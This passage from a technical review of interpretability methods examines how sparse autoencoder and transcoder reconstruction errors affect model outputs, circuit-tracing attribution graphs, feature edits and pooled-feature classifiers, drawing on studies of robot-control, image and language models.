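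To measure the effect on the output, they replaced the model's activations with the reconstruction plus either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error. Adding back either part reduced the extra loss caused by the reconstruction roughly in proportion to that part's size, though the linear part perhaps helped slightly more than expected. So the nonlinear error isn't especially harmful for its size, and separating the two parts is more useful for deciding how to reduce the error than for predicting which errors will matter.

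A better encoder helps little. Inference-time optimisation, which searches for better codes, reduced the unexplained variance by only 3 to 5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. Engels and colleagues suspect that the search mostly corrects easy linear errors such as shrinkage.

One proposal is to add a small dense path alongside the sparse features to carry the directions that SAEs fail to learn. The path has to be restricted to a few dimensions, because an unrestricted one could copy the whole activation and leave nothing for the features to represent. Even with a restricted path, part of the reconstruction would no longer consist of sparse features that a researcher can read.

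### Training a dictionary on the model's output

Another remedy is to change what the dictionary learns to preserve. Ordinary SAE training minimises ‖e‖², which treats every direction alike. End-to-end training runs the rest of the model on the reconstruction and penalizes the change in its predictions:

```
loss = KL(p ‖ q) + β ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ S(z)
```

Here p and q are the next-token probabilities of the original and altered models, and β weights the ordinary reconstruction error. With β = 0, the dictionary learns only from the model's output. A variant that needs less compute starts with a trained SAE and adds the output term for a short final stage of training.

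For small errors, the output term acts like a weighted squared error that counts sensitive directions more heavily. This can reverse which information the dictionary keeps. Suppose the two coordinates of an activation vary independently around zero, with variances of 1 and 100, and the dictionary can represent only one of them. With J = diag(10, 0.1) again:

| Coordinate the dictionary keeps | Squared error | R² | Squared change in the output |
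|---|---|---|---|
| the second (variance 100) | 1 | 99% | 10² × 1 = 100 |
| the first (variance 1) | 100 | 1% | 0.1² × 100 = 1 |

The dictionary in the bottom row has an R² of only 1%, but it changes the output a tenth as much as the one in the top row, which has an R² of 99%. Training on reconstruction error would still produce the top dictionary, because its squared error is smaller, while training on the output would produce the bottom one.

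However, the dictionary in the bottom row omits nearly all of the activation's variation, so it would badly mislead a researcher who wants to know what the activation contains. The omitted variation might matter on texts outside the training set, where the Jacobian is different.

With output training, the later layers may reach the right prediction through computations that the original model doesn't use, because many different activations can lead to the same prediction. Adding a penalty on differences at later layers makes this less likely. Output training also takes more compute, since each step has to run the remaining layers and calculate gradients through them. And because it directly minimises KL divergence, a low KL on text similar to the training data is weaker evidence of quality than it would be for an ordinary SAE. Tests on other text and comparisons of later activations are more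 independent checks.

Changing only the decoder may not be enough. In the ResNet-50 experiments, Kůr and colleagues fitted new functions that predicted the original output directly from the codes. These lowered the output error by at most about 9% compared with decoding the codes and running the rest of the network. Unless much better functions exist, the encoder had already discarded most of the missing information. These autoencoders used at most 50 concepts, far fewer than a typical SAE, so the figure may not apply to language models. Still, the result suggests training both the encoder and the decoder to reproduce the original output.

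### Small errors and discrete robot actions

The most extreme failure in these studies was in OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model. Grant and colleagues trained SAEs on it that reached an R² of 0.87 to 0.96. When they replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions at any layer except the last, the robot failed every task.

The base version of OpenVLA writes each robot action as seven tokens, one for each dimension of the movement. For each token, it divides the range of possible values into 256 bins and picks the one with the highest score (argmax). Each token then becomes part of the input for the next. Grant and colleagues attribute the failure to small reconstruction errors that change which bin scores highest, causing mistakes that compound over the seven tokens.

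Suppose the winning bin has a score of 5.00 and another has 4.95. An error that lowers the first score by 0.03 and raises the second by 0.03 changes the choice, although both scores have moved by less than 1%. If each token independently had a 95% chance of keeping its original bin, all seven would keep theirs only 70% of the time. The robot must also produce many actions in a row to finish a task, and each one is another chance for a bin to change.

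This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Neighbouring bins stand for almost the same movement, so a switch between them should do little harm. A serious mistake requires a jump to a distant bin or many small deviations that add up. The explanation also doesn't account for the exception at the last layer, where an error still passes through argmax. But an error there doesn't pass through further layers, and it can affect later tokens only through the bin the model chooses. The failure may therefore depend on amplification in the later layers as well as on the discrete choice.

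Inserting SAEs worked much better in OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that predicts continuous numbers. If a reconstruction error changes one of its outputs from 0.500 to 0.503, the arm moves slightly differently instead of jumping to another bin. Since both models have 7 billion parameters, Grant and colleagues conclude that the representation of actions determines whether SAE insertion works. But OpenVLA-OFT was also fine-tuned differently, and it predicts eight steps of movement in a single pass instead of feeding each action token back in before generating the next. The comparison can't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of switching to continuous outputs.

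Two tests on the base model could help. Feeding it the tokens the unmodified model chose, instead of its own altered ones, would remove the compounding within an action. Replacing argmax with a probability-weighted average of the bin values would remove the sudden jumps.

The paper gives two quite different success rates for OpenVLA-OFT:

| Reported success | Conditions |
|---|---|
| 99.2% | An appendix says that the continuous version "enables SAE intervention" at this rate, without giving the layer, task suite or number of episodes. |
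| 80.1% | The average over 32 layers and four LIBERO task suites, with 25 episodes for each combination and an SAE applied to each token separately. Without an SAE, success was 95.4%. |

The higher figure equals the model's success rate on one of the suites, LIBERO-Object, without an SAE, so it may be a baseline or the result at a particularly favourable layer. With SAEs inserted, the average on that suite was 86.6%. The 80.1% figure is better documented and is the safer estimate for a typical layer, but it doesn't show the decline after layer 20 in all four suites.

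Reconstruction quality doesn't explain the difference between the two versions of OpenVLA. The per-token SAEs for OpenVLA-OFT had an average normalised squared error of 0.072 (an R² of about 0.93), which is within the range for the base model. X-VLA, which also produces continuous actions, had a much lower error but a larger drop in success. Its per-token SAEs had an average error of 0.008 (an R² of about 0.99), a ninth of OpenVLA-OFT's, yet its success rate fell by 45 percentage points, from 95.2% to 50.6%, compared with 15 points for OpenVLA-OFT.

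## What happens when many layers are replaced, and what does adding the error back fix?

The robot experiments replaced one layer at a time. Researchers often replace every MLP at once to trace a language model's computation from prompt to answer, and each reconstruction then changes the input to the next dictionary. Adding the reconstruction errors back restores the original output whether the dictionaries are good or bad.

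### How errors build up

Trainers usually fit each transcoder to activations from the unmodified model. When all the transcoders run together, only the first is sure to receive such activations. Let h be the residual stream entering an MLP in the original model, h′ the stream at the same point in the replacement model, and d = h′ − h the drift between them. Leaving out attention and normalisation, one layer changes the drift like this:

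```
original:      h_next  = h  + MLP(h)
replacement:   h′_next = h′ + TC(h′)

d_next = d + [TC(h′) − TC(h)] − e,     where e = MLP(h) − TC(h)
```

The residual stream carries the existing drift d forward. The bracketed term is the transcoder's response to the altered input, and e is its error on the original activation. Testing each layer alone measures only e.

The bracket can shrink the drift or enlarge it. Suppose each layer multiplies the existing drift by a factor g and then adds a new error of length 1 in the same direction:

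| g | Drift after 1 layer | Drift after 10 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 26 |

Testing the layers one at a time would give identical results for all three rows. If g is 1 and the new errors point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the typical drift after ten layers is only √10, or about 3.2. Errors can also do damage through attention, because an altered residual stream can change which earlier tokens a position attends to.

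Residual-stream SAEs behave slightly differently because each one overwrites the whole stream, so drift from earlier layers passes through an encoder at every layer. The encoder may remove some of this drift or turn it into features that were not active in the original model.

When a replacement model fails, comparing TC(h′) with MLP(h′) shows whether a transcoder still approximates its MLP on the altered inputs, and comparing h′ with h shows how far the residual stream has drifted. A researcher can also add the replacements one at a time from the first layer and record the output KL divergence after each.

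### Three end-to-end results

At the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature in this kind of transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer but helps to reconstruct the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones:

```
ŷ_ℓ = W(1→ℓ) z_1 + W(2→ℓ) z_2 + … + W(ℓ→ℓ) z_ℓ
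```

Here z_k is the code at layer k, and W(k→ℓ) is the decoder that writes from layer k to layer ℓ. The largest version had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The researchers added no error terms and let attention run normally on the altered stream. The replacement model's top next-token prediction matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts.

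That figure comes from a test that used only tokens the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the replacement model got half of them wrong when the original had them all right. The filter also removed predictions too confident for a moderate error to change, so agreement on ordinary text might be higher. Separate transcoders for each layer, with the same total number of features, matched the original model less often.

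In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) ran a similar test on FLUX.1[schnell], which generates an image from a text prompt in four denoising steps. The first 19 of its 57 blocks have separate MLPs for image and text. The researchers trained transcoders for both MLPs in 16 of these blocks and replaced all 32 MLPs with them at once, again without error terms and with attention running normally. They left the other 41 blocks unchanged.

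Over 512 prompts, the original and altered final latents (the compressed images that a decoder turns into pixels) had a mean cosine similarity of 0.784. For two vectors of equal length, this means that the squared distance between them is 43% of the squared length of either one. The images still kept the overall composition and style, and differed mostly in textures, small objects and edges. Mazur and colleagues conclude that the transcoders are accurate enough for circuit analysis. The images show that the replacement model still works, but a cosine of 0.784 is hard to judge without a baseline, such as the similarity between latents for two different prompts that start from the same noise.

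The highest agreement figure, which is also the hardest to interpret, comes from *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied language models that keep a store of facts about a user. The models extract facts from conversations (Write), decide whether to add, update, delete or ignore them (Manage), and answer questions from the store (Read). The researchers used transcoders for every MLP in four Qwen-3 models and compared each replacement model with its original on one next-token prediction per prompt, with 50 prompts for each stage. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the two agreed on 98.7% of predictions, which corresponds to 148 of 150, and the mean KL divergence was 0.0004.

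Mao and colleagues don't specify whether this replacement model included error terms or frozen attention. The version they used for tracing circuits had both. If the tested version did too, its outputs should have matched the original model's except for rounding errors, and two mismatches would be unsurprising in 16-bit arithmetic. If it had neither, replacing 28 MLPs barely changed the output, which would be an impressive result. The outputs were also relatively easy to match, because the prompts ended partway through a structured answer and, at the Manage stage, the model had only four actions to choose from.

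The distinction matters for one of the paper's main findings, because the researchers cite the 98.7% agreement to rule out poor transcoders as the reason they found no causal features for Write or Read in the 0.6B model. Only a test without error terms could rule that out. The very low KL divergence fits a test with error terms better, although easy prompts could also produce it. Repeating the measurement with shuffled transcoder weights would show which test was run, because agreement would stay high only if the error terms were responsible for it.

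| Study | MLPs replaced | Error terms | Attention | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | all, in an 18-layer language model | none | ran normally | same top token on 50% of selected prompts |
| Mazur and colleagues | 32, in 16 of an image model's 57 blocks | none | ran normally | mean latent cosine of 0.784 |
| Mao and colleagues | all 28, in Qwen-3 0.6B | not stated | not stated | same top token on 98.7% of 150 prompts |

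### The local replacement model

A replacement model that gets half its answers wrong is a poor guide to how the original reached them. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version for each prompt, called a local replacement model. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* calls the uncorrected version a full replacement model. The construction goes as follows:

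1. Run the original model on the prompt. Store every MLP output, every attention pattern (the weights that determine how much each position draws on the others) and the number by which each normalisation step divides.
2. Run each transcoder on the stored MLP input. Record its active features and its error, e = MLP(x) − TC(x), at every layer and token position.
3. Replace each MLP with TC(x) + e, and treat e as a constant.
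4. Freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors at their stored values. Attention still moves information between positions, but in fixed proportions.
5. Trace the effects between features. The only nonlinearity left is the function that decides whether a feature is active, so each feature's score before that function is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model.

As in Dunefsky and colleagues' work, the contribution of an earlier feature s to a later feature t is the earlier feature's value times a weight:

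```
A(s→t) = z_s × w(s→t)
```

The weight now covers every path from the earlier feature's decoder to the later feature's encoder, including paths that reach other token positions through the frozen attention. Researchers draw these contributions as an attribution graph, whose nodes are features, input tokens, output scores and reconstruction errors. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* computes these graphs from trained transcoders.

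As an example, suppose a target feature receives these contributions, with the biases set to zero:

| Source | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Feature B | 2 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Input token | – | – | 0.4 |
| Reconstruction error | – | – | 0.6 |
| Total | | | 2.0 |

Suppose a target feature has a threshold of 1.5. Its value is 2.0 with the error included, so it is active, but without the error its value would be 1.4 and it would stay off. A graph can therefore include features that wouldn't be active with the transcoders alone.

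The local replacement model necessarily reproduces the original output on the prompt used to compute its error terms. The first layer receives its original input x, so adding the error e = MLP(x) − TC(x) to the transcoder output TC(x) gives MLP(x). The next layer then also receives its original input, and the same argument applies all the way to the output. As with the residual write-back at a single layer, the quality of the dictionary makes no difference, and the output would match even if the transcoder always returned zero.

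The match also says nothing about how the model responds to a change. Suppose an MLP computes x², the prompt gives x = 2, and two transcoders each get the error constant they need:

| | Output at x = 2 | Output at x = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, x² | 4 | 6.25 |
| TC(x) = 3x, with e = −2 | 4 | 5.5 |
| TC(x) = 0, with e = 4 | 4 | 4 |

All three agree at x = 2. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it farther away. This comparison is slightly too favorable to the local replacement model, which is only guaranteed to match the value at that point, while a first-order Taylor approximation also matches the slope.

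Mazur and colleagues tested how closely the local replacement model matches their image model by substituting it at one denoising step at a time. The mean cosine similarity of the final latents was 0.985 for substitution at the first step and 1.000 at the last. They attribute the shortfall to rounding differences, which the later steps amplify. The full replacement model's similarity of 0.784, by contrast, reflects the transcoders' errors.

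Because attention is frozen, the graph also can't show why a position drew on one token and not another. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". It leaves out the interesting step, where the model attended to that token because "Aunt" came before it.

### How much passes through the errors

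A local replacement model's output always matches the original model's, so its quality depends on how much it relies on the errors to do so. An error node sends contributions to later nodes but receives none, so tracing stops there. Ameisen and colleagues measure this reliance with two scores. The completeness score is the share of nodes' incoming contributions that comes from features or input tokens, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to input tokens rather than errors.

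On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. The replacement score is lower than the completeness score because a path has to avoid errors at every step. If 80% of the influence avoids errors at each step, 64% is left after two steps and 41% after four. Graphs from the cross-layer transcoder lose influence at fewer steps because their paths are shorter, with an average length of 2.3 on another example, compared with 3.7 for the per-layer transcoders.

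Shorter paths can misrepresent the original model's computation. If the model strengthens a signal over several layers, a cross-layer feature can write the final result to all of them directly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a small artificial model whose true computation is known, a cross-layer transcoder can turn a computation with several steps into a sum of single-step ones and still match the model's behaviour. Common sparsity penalties can encourage this. A higher replacement score could therefore come from a less accurate account of the mechanism.

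Researchers also remove minor nodes to make graphs readable. The removed nodes then count as errors, so the published graph can explain noticeably less than the full one. In one of Anthropic's examples, going from 236 nodes to 55 lowered completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

The errors can vary a lot between inputs and between parts of a model. In Mazur and colleagues' pruned graphs, earlier features carried 84% of the attribution for text features but 46% for image features, where error nodes carried 30%. These error nodes include contributions from features that the search didn't follow further. Ameisen and colleagues describe a worse case, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

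### Perturbing the graph

A graph predicts what would happen if a feature changed, and researchers can test these predictions in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues took the graphs for 20 prompts, switched off each feature in turn, and measured how much each later feature changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs assigned, where 1 would mean the two orderings matched exactly.

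As the researchers point out, part of this agreement is close to automatic. Suppose that, according to a graph, feature A activates B, B activates C, and C raises the score of a token. A's direct effect on B runs through fixed weights, and the experiment also holds attention fixed, so suppressing A will almost certainly reduce B. The meaningful test is whether C and the token's score also change.

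A stricter test is to make the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, with attention frozen in both, and compare the effects in later layers. One layer after the change, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences then grew considerably with each layer. The direction of the response became less accurate gradually, but its size could become very wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. The researchers suspect that frozen normalisation causes the errors in size, because it stops the local model from rescaling a vector that has grown.

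Adding the error back stops errors from building up only while nothing upstream changes, because the stored error e = MLP(x) − TC(x) is correct only for the original input x. After an upstream edit changes the input to x′, the correct error is MLP(x′) − TC(x′), which requires running the original MLP again. Doing that at every layer gives the original model's true response but no longer tests the transcoders. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better but did slightly worse in this test.

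Most of Anthropic's tests of specific explanations were less strict. The researchers usually changed a group of related features, tried several layers, reported the layer with the largest effect, and checked whether other features and outputs moved in the expected direction. Passing these tests supports the broad outline of a graph, but is weaker evidence for individual connections or their strengths.

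In Mazur and colleagues' graphs, the text stream's share of the attribution fell from 89.9% at the first denoising step to 5.4% at the last, which suggests that edits to text features should work only early on. They tested the graphs on finished images, which annotators labelled without knowing the condition. Suppressing features for "cat" in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, while suppressing them in the last two removed it from none.

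But a successful edit doesn't always show that the graph was needed. In another experiment, the researchers tried to make the model draw objects in unusual colours, such as a white stop sign, by suppressing the image feature for red along with three text features. When they picked the text features from the graph, 82.1% of images had the requested colour, compared with 76.7% when they picked ones that tended to be active together with the red feature. The difference wasn't statistically significant. Suppressing the graph's choices destroyed the object less often (13.8% against 21.7%), but that gap shrank to 2.5 points when a vision-language model labelled the images.

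### The null edit

Editing a single feature raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction also discards the reconstruction error, so the measured effect combines the edit with that loss. Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of questions correctly. Using the unedited reconstruction lowers this to 75%, and also setting one feature to zero lowers it to 73%.

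Compared with the original model, accuracy fell by 7 points, but 5 of those disappeared before anyone touched the feature. The unedited reconstruction is the null edit, and measured against it the feature accounts for 2 points. Those 2 points are the feature's effect in a model that has already lost the error. To find its effect in the original model, the researcher has to use the residual write-back, which keeps the error. The result might look like this:

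| | Feature unchanged | Feature set to zero | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error kept | 80% | 77% | 3 points |
| Error discarded | 75% | 73% | 2 points |

The two drops can differ. Here, discarding the error may already have made some of the answers that depend on the feature wrong, which leaves fewer for the edit to change. Discarding the error can also make the edit cause a larger drop, if the error contains a second copy of the information that normally makes up for the missing feature.

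A damaging null edit can also hide a feature's effect. In OpenVLA, the unedited reconstruction alone made the robot fail at nearly every layer. Zeroing a feature at those layers couldn't reduce success any further, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the feature did nothing.

Small differences in accuracy may be sampling noise. With 500 questions, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 2 points. Both conditions use the same questions, so comparing them question by question removes much of this noise.

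Another control is to change unrelated features in the same way. Mao and colleagues add only the decoded change to the MLP's output. They compare the ten most important features in a circuit with random active features from the same layers and token position. In the 0.6B model, zeroing the Manage features changed the probability of the model's chosen token by 0.259 more than zeroing random ones did. For the Write features, the difference was 0.004. Because both edits use the same code, side effects of the procedure should largely cancel in this comparison.

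If a study discards the error, editing control features can partly stand in for a null edit. When Mazur and colleagues edited a feature, they used the transcoder to compute that feature's MLP, apparently without adding the error back. In an experiment that removed reflections from images, they also edited control features, and the annotator judged all of those images unchanged. Swapping in the transcoder therefore caused no visible damage in that experiment, but the result doesn't cover their other edits, which involved different layers and prompts.

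### What remains after adding the error back

Writing the residual back removes the confound, but the model might still never produce the edited activation itself. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values, because setting them to zero changed the predictions too little. These features can't be negative in normal operation, so the later layers received unfamiliar inputs.

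The strength of an edit can change or even reverse the conclusion. Mazur and colleagues moved an object from the left of an image to the right by amplifying a feature for "right" and inverting one for "left". At a strength of 3, almost nothing happened. At 10, the edit worked in 85% of images, and at 30, annotators found 59 of 80 images degraded beyond recognition. In Mao and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model, multiplying the Write and Read features by 5 lowered the share of facts recalled from 83.8% to 21.8%, but multiplying them by 10 raised it to 86.6%.

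The error can also keep the information that the edit was supposed to remove. Suppose a property has a value of 5 along some direction, but shrinkage leads the dictionary to assign its feature a value of 4, leaving 1 in the error. If the researcher sets the feature to zero and keeps the error, a value of 1 remains in that direction. A later neuron with a threshold of 0.5 would respond as before, and the feature would seem irrelevant. Real SAE errors contain systematic information, since Engels and colleagues could partly predict them from the activation.

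A null result from a residual edit is therefore ambiguous, since the model may not use the property or may be reading it from the error. One check is to train a simple classifier to detect the property in the edited activations. If it succeeds, the information is still there, although the model may not use it. Another is to remove everything along the feature's direction u, from the reconstruction and the error together:

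```
h′ = h − (u·h) u,     where u has length one
```

In the example, this takes the value from 5 to 0. It also removes part of every other feature whose direction isn't at right angles to u. Comparing the effect with that of removing a random direction with a similar value gives some idea of how much comes from the size of the change alone.

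## How do conclusions change with the way token features are combined?

Many studies only read SAE features, using them to classify, search or compare whole texts. An SAE gives every token its own code, so researchers have to combine, or pool, these codes into one per text. Different pooling rules can lead to opposite conclusions from the same features.

### Six pooling rules

Let z_t be the value of one feature at token t in a text of n tokens. These are the common ways to turn z_1, …, z_n into a single number:

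| Rule | Computation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (z_1 + … + z_n) / n | How active is the feature on average? |
| Maximum | largest z_t | How strongly does it fire at its strongest token? |
| Sum | z_1 + … + z_n | How much activation does the text contain in total? |
| Last token | z_n | Is the feature active once the model has read everything? |
| Top-N per token | at each token, set all but the N strongest features to zero, then sum | How much does the feature add at tokens where it is among the strongest? |
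| Fired at all | 1 if any z_t is above zero, otherwise 0 | Does the feature appear anywhere? |

The last-token rule ignores the codes at every other position. The final token's codes can still include information from earlier tokens, because attention may have carried it forward, but they miss information that remains only at earlier positions.

Suppose a four-token text activates two features. Feature A has the values (0, 0, 8, 0) and feature B has the values (2, 2, 2, 2). The text then doubles in length, and in the second half A is silent while B stays at 2:

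| Rule | A, 4 tokens | B, 4 tokens | A, 8 tokens | B, 8 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Last token | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Mean | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Top-1 per token | 8 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Fired at all | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the short text, feature A ranks first by maximum and feature B ranks first by last token, while the two tie on the mean, the sum and whether they fired at all. All of these results are correct, but they measure different things. If A responds to threats and B to formal writing, it makes sense to use the maximum to find texts that contain a threat and the mean to find formal texts.

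Doubling the text's length breaks the tie in favour of B under both the mean and the sum. They always rank the features of a single text in the same order, because the sum is the mean times the number of tokens. They can disagree when the texts being compared differ in length. In the longer text, B's sum doubles while its mean stays the same. A's sum doesn't change, but its mean halves even though the threat is still there.

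The maximum and "fired at all" depend on length in another way, since a longer text gives a feature more chances to fire. If a feature fires by mistake on 1% of tokens, independently, the chance of at least one mistake is 47% in a text of 64 tokens and 99% in a text of 512. In a collection of long documents, almost every document would then seem to contain the feature.

### Averaging before or after encoding

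"Mean-pooled SAE features" can refer to two different computations. A researcher can encode every token and average the codes, or average the activations and encode the result once. Let a_t be the feature's pre-activation at token t, meaning its score before the function f decides whether it is active:

```
encode, then average:   (f(a_1) + … + f(a_n)) / n
average, then encode:   f((a_1 + … + a_n) / n)
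```

Averaging tokens before or after the encoder's matrix multiplication and biases gives the same result, but the order matters for the function f. For example, if f is ReLU and two tokens have pre-activations of 3 and −5, encoding first gives (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5. Averaging first gives −1, which ReLU turns into 0, so the feature disappears.

With ReLU, averaging token activations before encoding never gives a larger feature value than encoding each token and then averaging, but with a threshold it can. For example, if a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 1 and pre-activations of 1.2 and 0.9 on two tokens, encoding first gives (1.2 + 0)/2 = 0.6, while averaging first gives 1.05, which is above the threshold.

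Averaging activations before encoding favours features that are active throughout a passage over those that respond to a single word. In a passage of 32 tokens, suppose a feature has a pre-activation of 8 at one token and −1 at the other 31. Its average pre-activation is −23/32, or about −0.7, so it stays off. Encoding each token before averaging gives 8/32 = 0.25, and maximum pooling gives 8.

### Classifiers built on pooled features

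Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, compared pooling rules on tasks such as detecting toxic posts and attempts to bypass a model's safety training. They ran texts through three Gemma 2 models, encoded the residual stream with Gemma Scope SAEs, pooled the codes across tokens and trained a logistic regression classifier on the result. The pooling rules were plain sums, the top 20 or 50 features per token, and binary versions of each.

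The binary code gives a feature a 1 if its summed activation is above 1, which is not quite the same as recording whether it fired at all. A feature that fires once at 0.9 gets a 0, while one that fires at 0.3 on each of four tokens sums to 1.2 and gets a 1. In a text half as long, with only two such tokens, the second feature would also get a 0. The code therefore still depends on length, though much less than the raw sum does.

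The two baselines were TF-IDF, which represents a text by its words and gives rarer words more weight, and a classifier on the model's raw activation at the last token. The researchers scored every method with macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages over the classes. The SAE classifiers scored above 0.8 overall, and the binary code built from all features beat both baselines in most tasks.

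Top-N pooling improved as N grew and at best scored slightly higher than the binary code. The improvement makes sense because the researchers chose SAEs with an average of about 100 active features per token, so N = 20 discards most of them, and a large enough N gives the plain sum.

The advantage over raw activations differs between experiments. When Gallifant and colleagues varied the amount of training data for toxicity detection in several languages, they reported F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90 for the binary SAE features and 0.80 to 0.85 for raw activations. But the two are almost tied in a more detailed table for the same task. Across 12 combinations of model, layer and translation, the SAE features scored higher in seven, lower in four and the same in one, and the gap was never more than 0.014.

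A larger problem is that the main comparison changes two things at once. The SAE classifier uses all the tokens, and the raw-activation classifier uses only the last one. Suppose a complete experiment gave these made-up scores:

| | Last token | Pooled over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| SAE features | 0.79 | 0.87 |

With the same pooling, SAE features add 1 point, as the two cells in the right-hand column show. The 7-point difference between the top left and bottom right cells also includes 6 points from the change in pooling.

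Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, included a stronger baseline. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a model's internal state. One of their baselines combined the raw activations with attention pooling. In its usual form, this method learns a vector q and gives tokens with a higher score q·h_t more weight in the average:

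```
w_t    = exp(q·h_t) / (exp(q·h_1) + … + exp(q·h_n))
pooled = w_1 h_1 + … + w_n h_n
```

According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, adding this baseline reduced the apparent advantage of pooled SAE features.

The two results don't have to conflict, because pooled SAE features can beat the raw activation at the last token and still have little advantage over raw activations from every token. But Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the baseline may not explain the whole difference between the studies. Gallifant and colleagues also used all the features, whereas the probing work they compare their results with selected a small number, and they suggest this could matter too.

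A matched comparison of SAE features and raw activations would use the same model, layer, texts, training split, feature-selection method, classifier and pooling for both. If only the raw-activation classifier can learn how much weight to give each token, it has an advantage over an SAE classifier that pools with a fixed maximum or sum.

Applying the same pooling to SAE features and raw activations is easy for the mean but less clear for the maximum. SAE features are never negative, and a high value is meaningful. A raw coordinate can be negative, and its maximum depends on the arbitrary axes in which the model stores its activations. A fairer equivalent for raw activations is to train a linear probe that scores each token, then take the highest score in the text.

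Even when both are mean-pooled, SAE features could outperform raw activations simply because the encoder applies a nonlinear function before pooling, regardless of which features it learned. Any such function can preserve differences between texts that averaging raw activations removes. Suppose activations have one coordinate, with token values of 1 and −1 in one text and 0 and 0 in another. Both texts have a raw mean of 0, but after ReLU the means are 0.5 and 0, so a classifier can tell them apart. An encoder with random weights and the same number of active features would show how much of the gain comes from the nonlinearity alone.

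### Scores that follow particular words

A pooled score describes a whole text but may come from only a few words, so a label for the whole text, such as "reasoning", may not fit the feature. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* on features that appeared to represent reasoning.

They took 1,000 texts containing step-by-step reasoning and 1,000 ordinary web texts, cut them into pieces of 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's maximum value in each piece. Taking the maximum reduces the influence of repeated words, and using pieces of the same size controls for length. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. If the averages are 5 and 3 and both groups have a standard deviation of 2, d is 1. They kept the top 100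 features in each test as candidates.

For each candidate feature, the researchers found the 30 vocabulary tokens with the highest average activation and calculated their share of the feature's total activation. Across 14 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 30% and 78% of the candidates got more than half of their activation from these 30 tokens. A word such as "wait", which is common when a model reconsiders an answer, can therefore produce a high score for a whole passage.

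Concentration alone doesn't show that a feature has a shallow meaning. A feature that fires at only 25 positions in the dataset can involve at most 25 different tokens, so it would score 100% whatever it represents. A stronger test is to put the words into texts that contain no reasoning, which Ma and colleagues did as follows:

1. Find the tokens and short phrases that activate the feature most strongly in the reasoning texts.
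2. Insert a few of them into ordinary text. The researchers put three tokens at the start, spread them through the text or used them to replace random words. In other versions, they inserted two-word or three-word phrases, or tokens together with the words that usually come before them.
3. Compare the feature's activation before and after the insertion, using Cohen's d.
4. Classify the feature by its largest response to any of these insertions. A d of at least 0.8 counts as a large effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.2 as small.

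In the main experiments, 45% to 90% of the candidates showed at least a small effect, and 23% to 66% showed a large one. In two Gemma 2 models, 43% to 56% showed at least a small effect but only 1% to 8% showed a large one, so the extent of the problem varies between models and their dictionaries. Taking the largest response also biases the results towards the explanation that words drive the feature, because each additional kind of insertion is another chance to find an effect.

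Maximum pooling makes a score especially easy to change by replacing a single word. If a feature is inactive throughout a text of 64 tokens and one replaced word activates it with a value of 8, the maximum rises from 0 to 8, while the mean rises to only 0.125. The feature still depends on that word under mean pooling, but an ordinary passage would need to contain many such words, or produce a very strong response, for a researcher to mistake it for reasoning.

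The test shows that a word is enough to activate the feature, but the feature could also respond to reasoning expressed without that word. For candidates that didn't react to inserted words, the researchers asked a language model to write ordinary texts that activated each feature, and to paraphrase reasoning texts so that the feature stopped firing. None of the 248 features examined in the main experiments met the paper's criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. The criteria are strict because a single feature has to respond to reasoning in any wording and ignore everything else. As the researchers note, the model could still represent reasoning across many features.

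### Maximum pooling in a safety filter

Maximum pooling can be useful when an application needs to respond to a few words. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a filter that checks a language model's output as it is generated and stops the model when the text becomes unsafe. They used maximum pooling to choose the filter's features because a short phrase can make a whole response unsafe, and averaging would dilute that phrase's effect.

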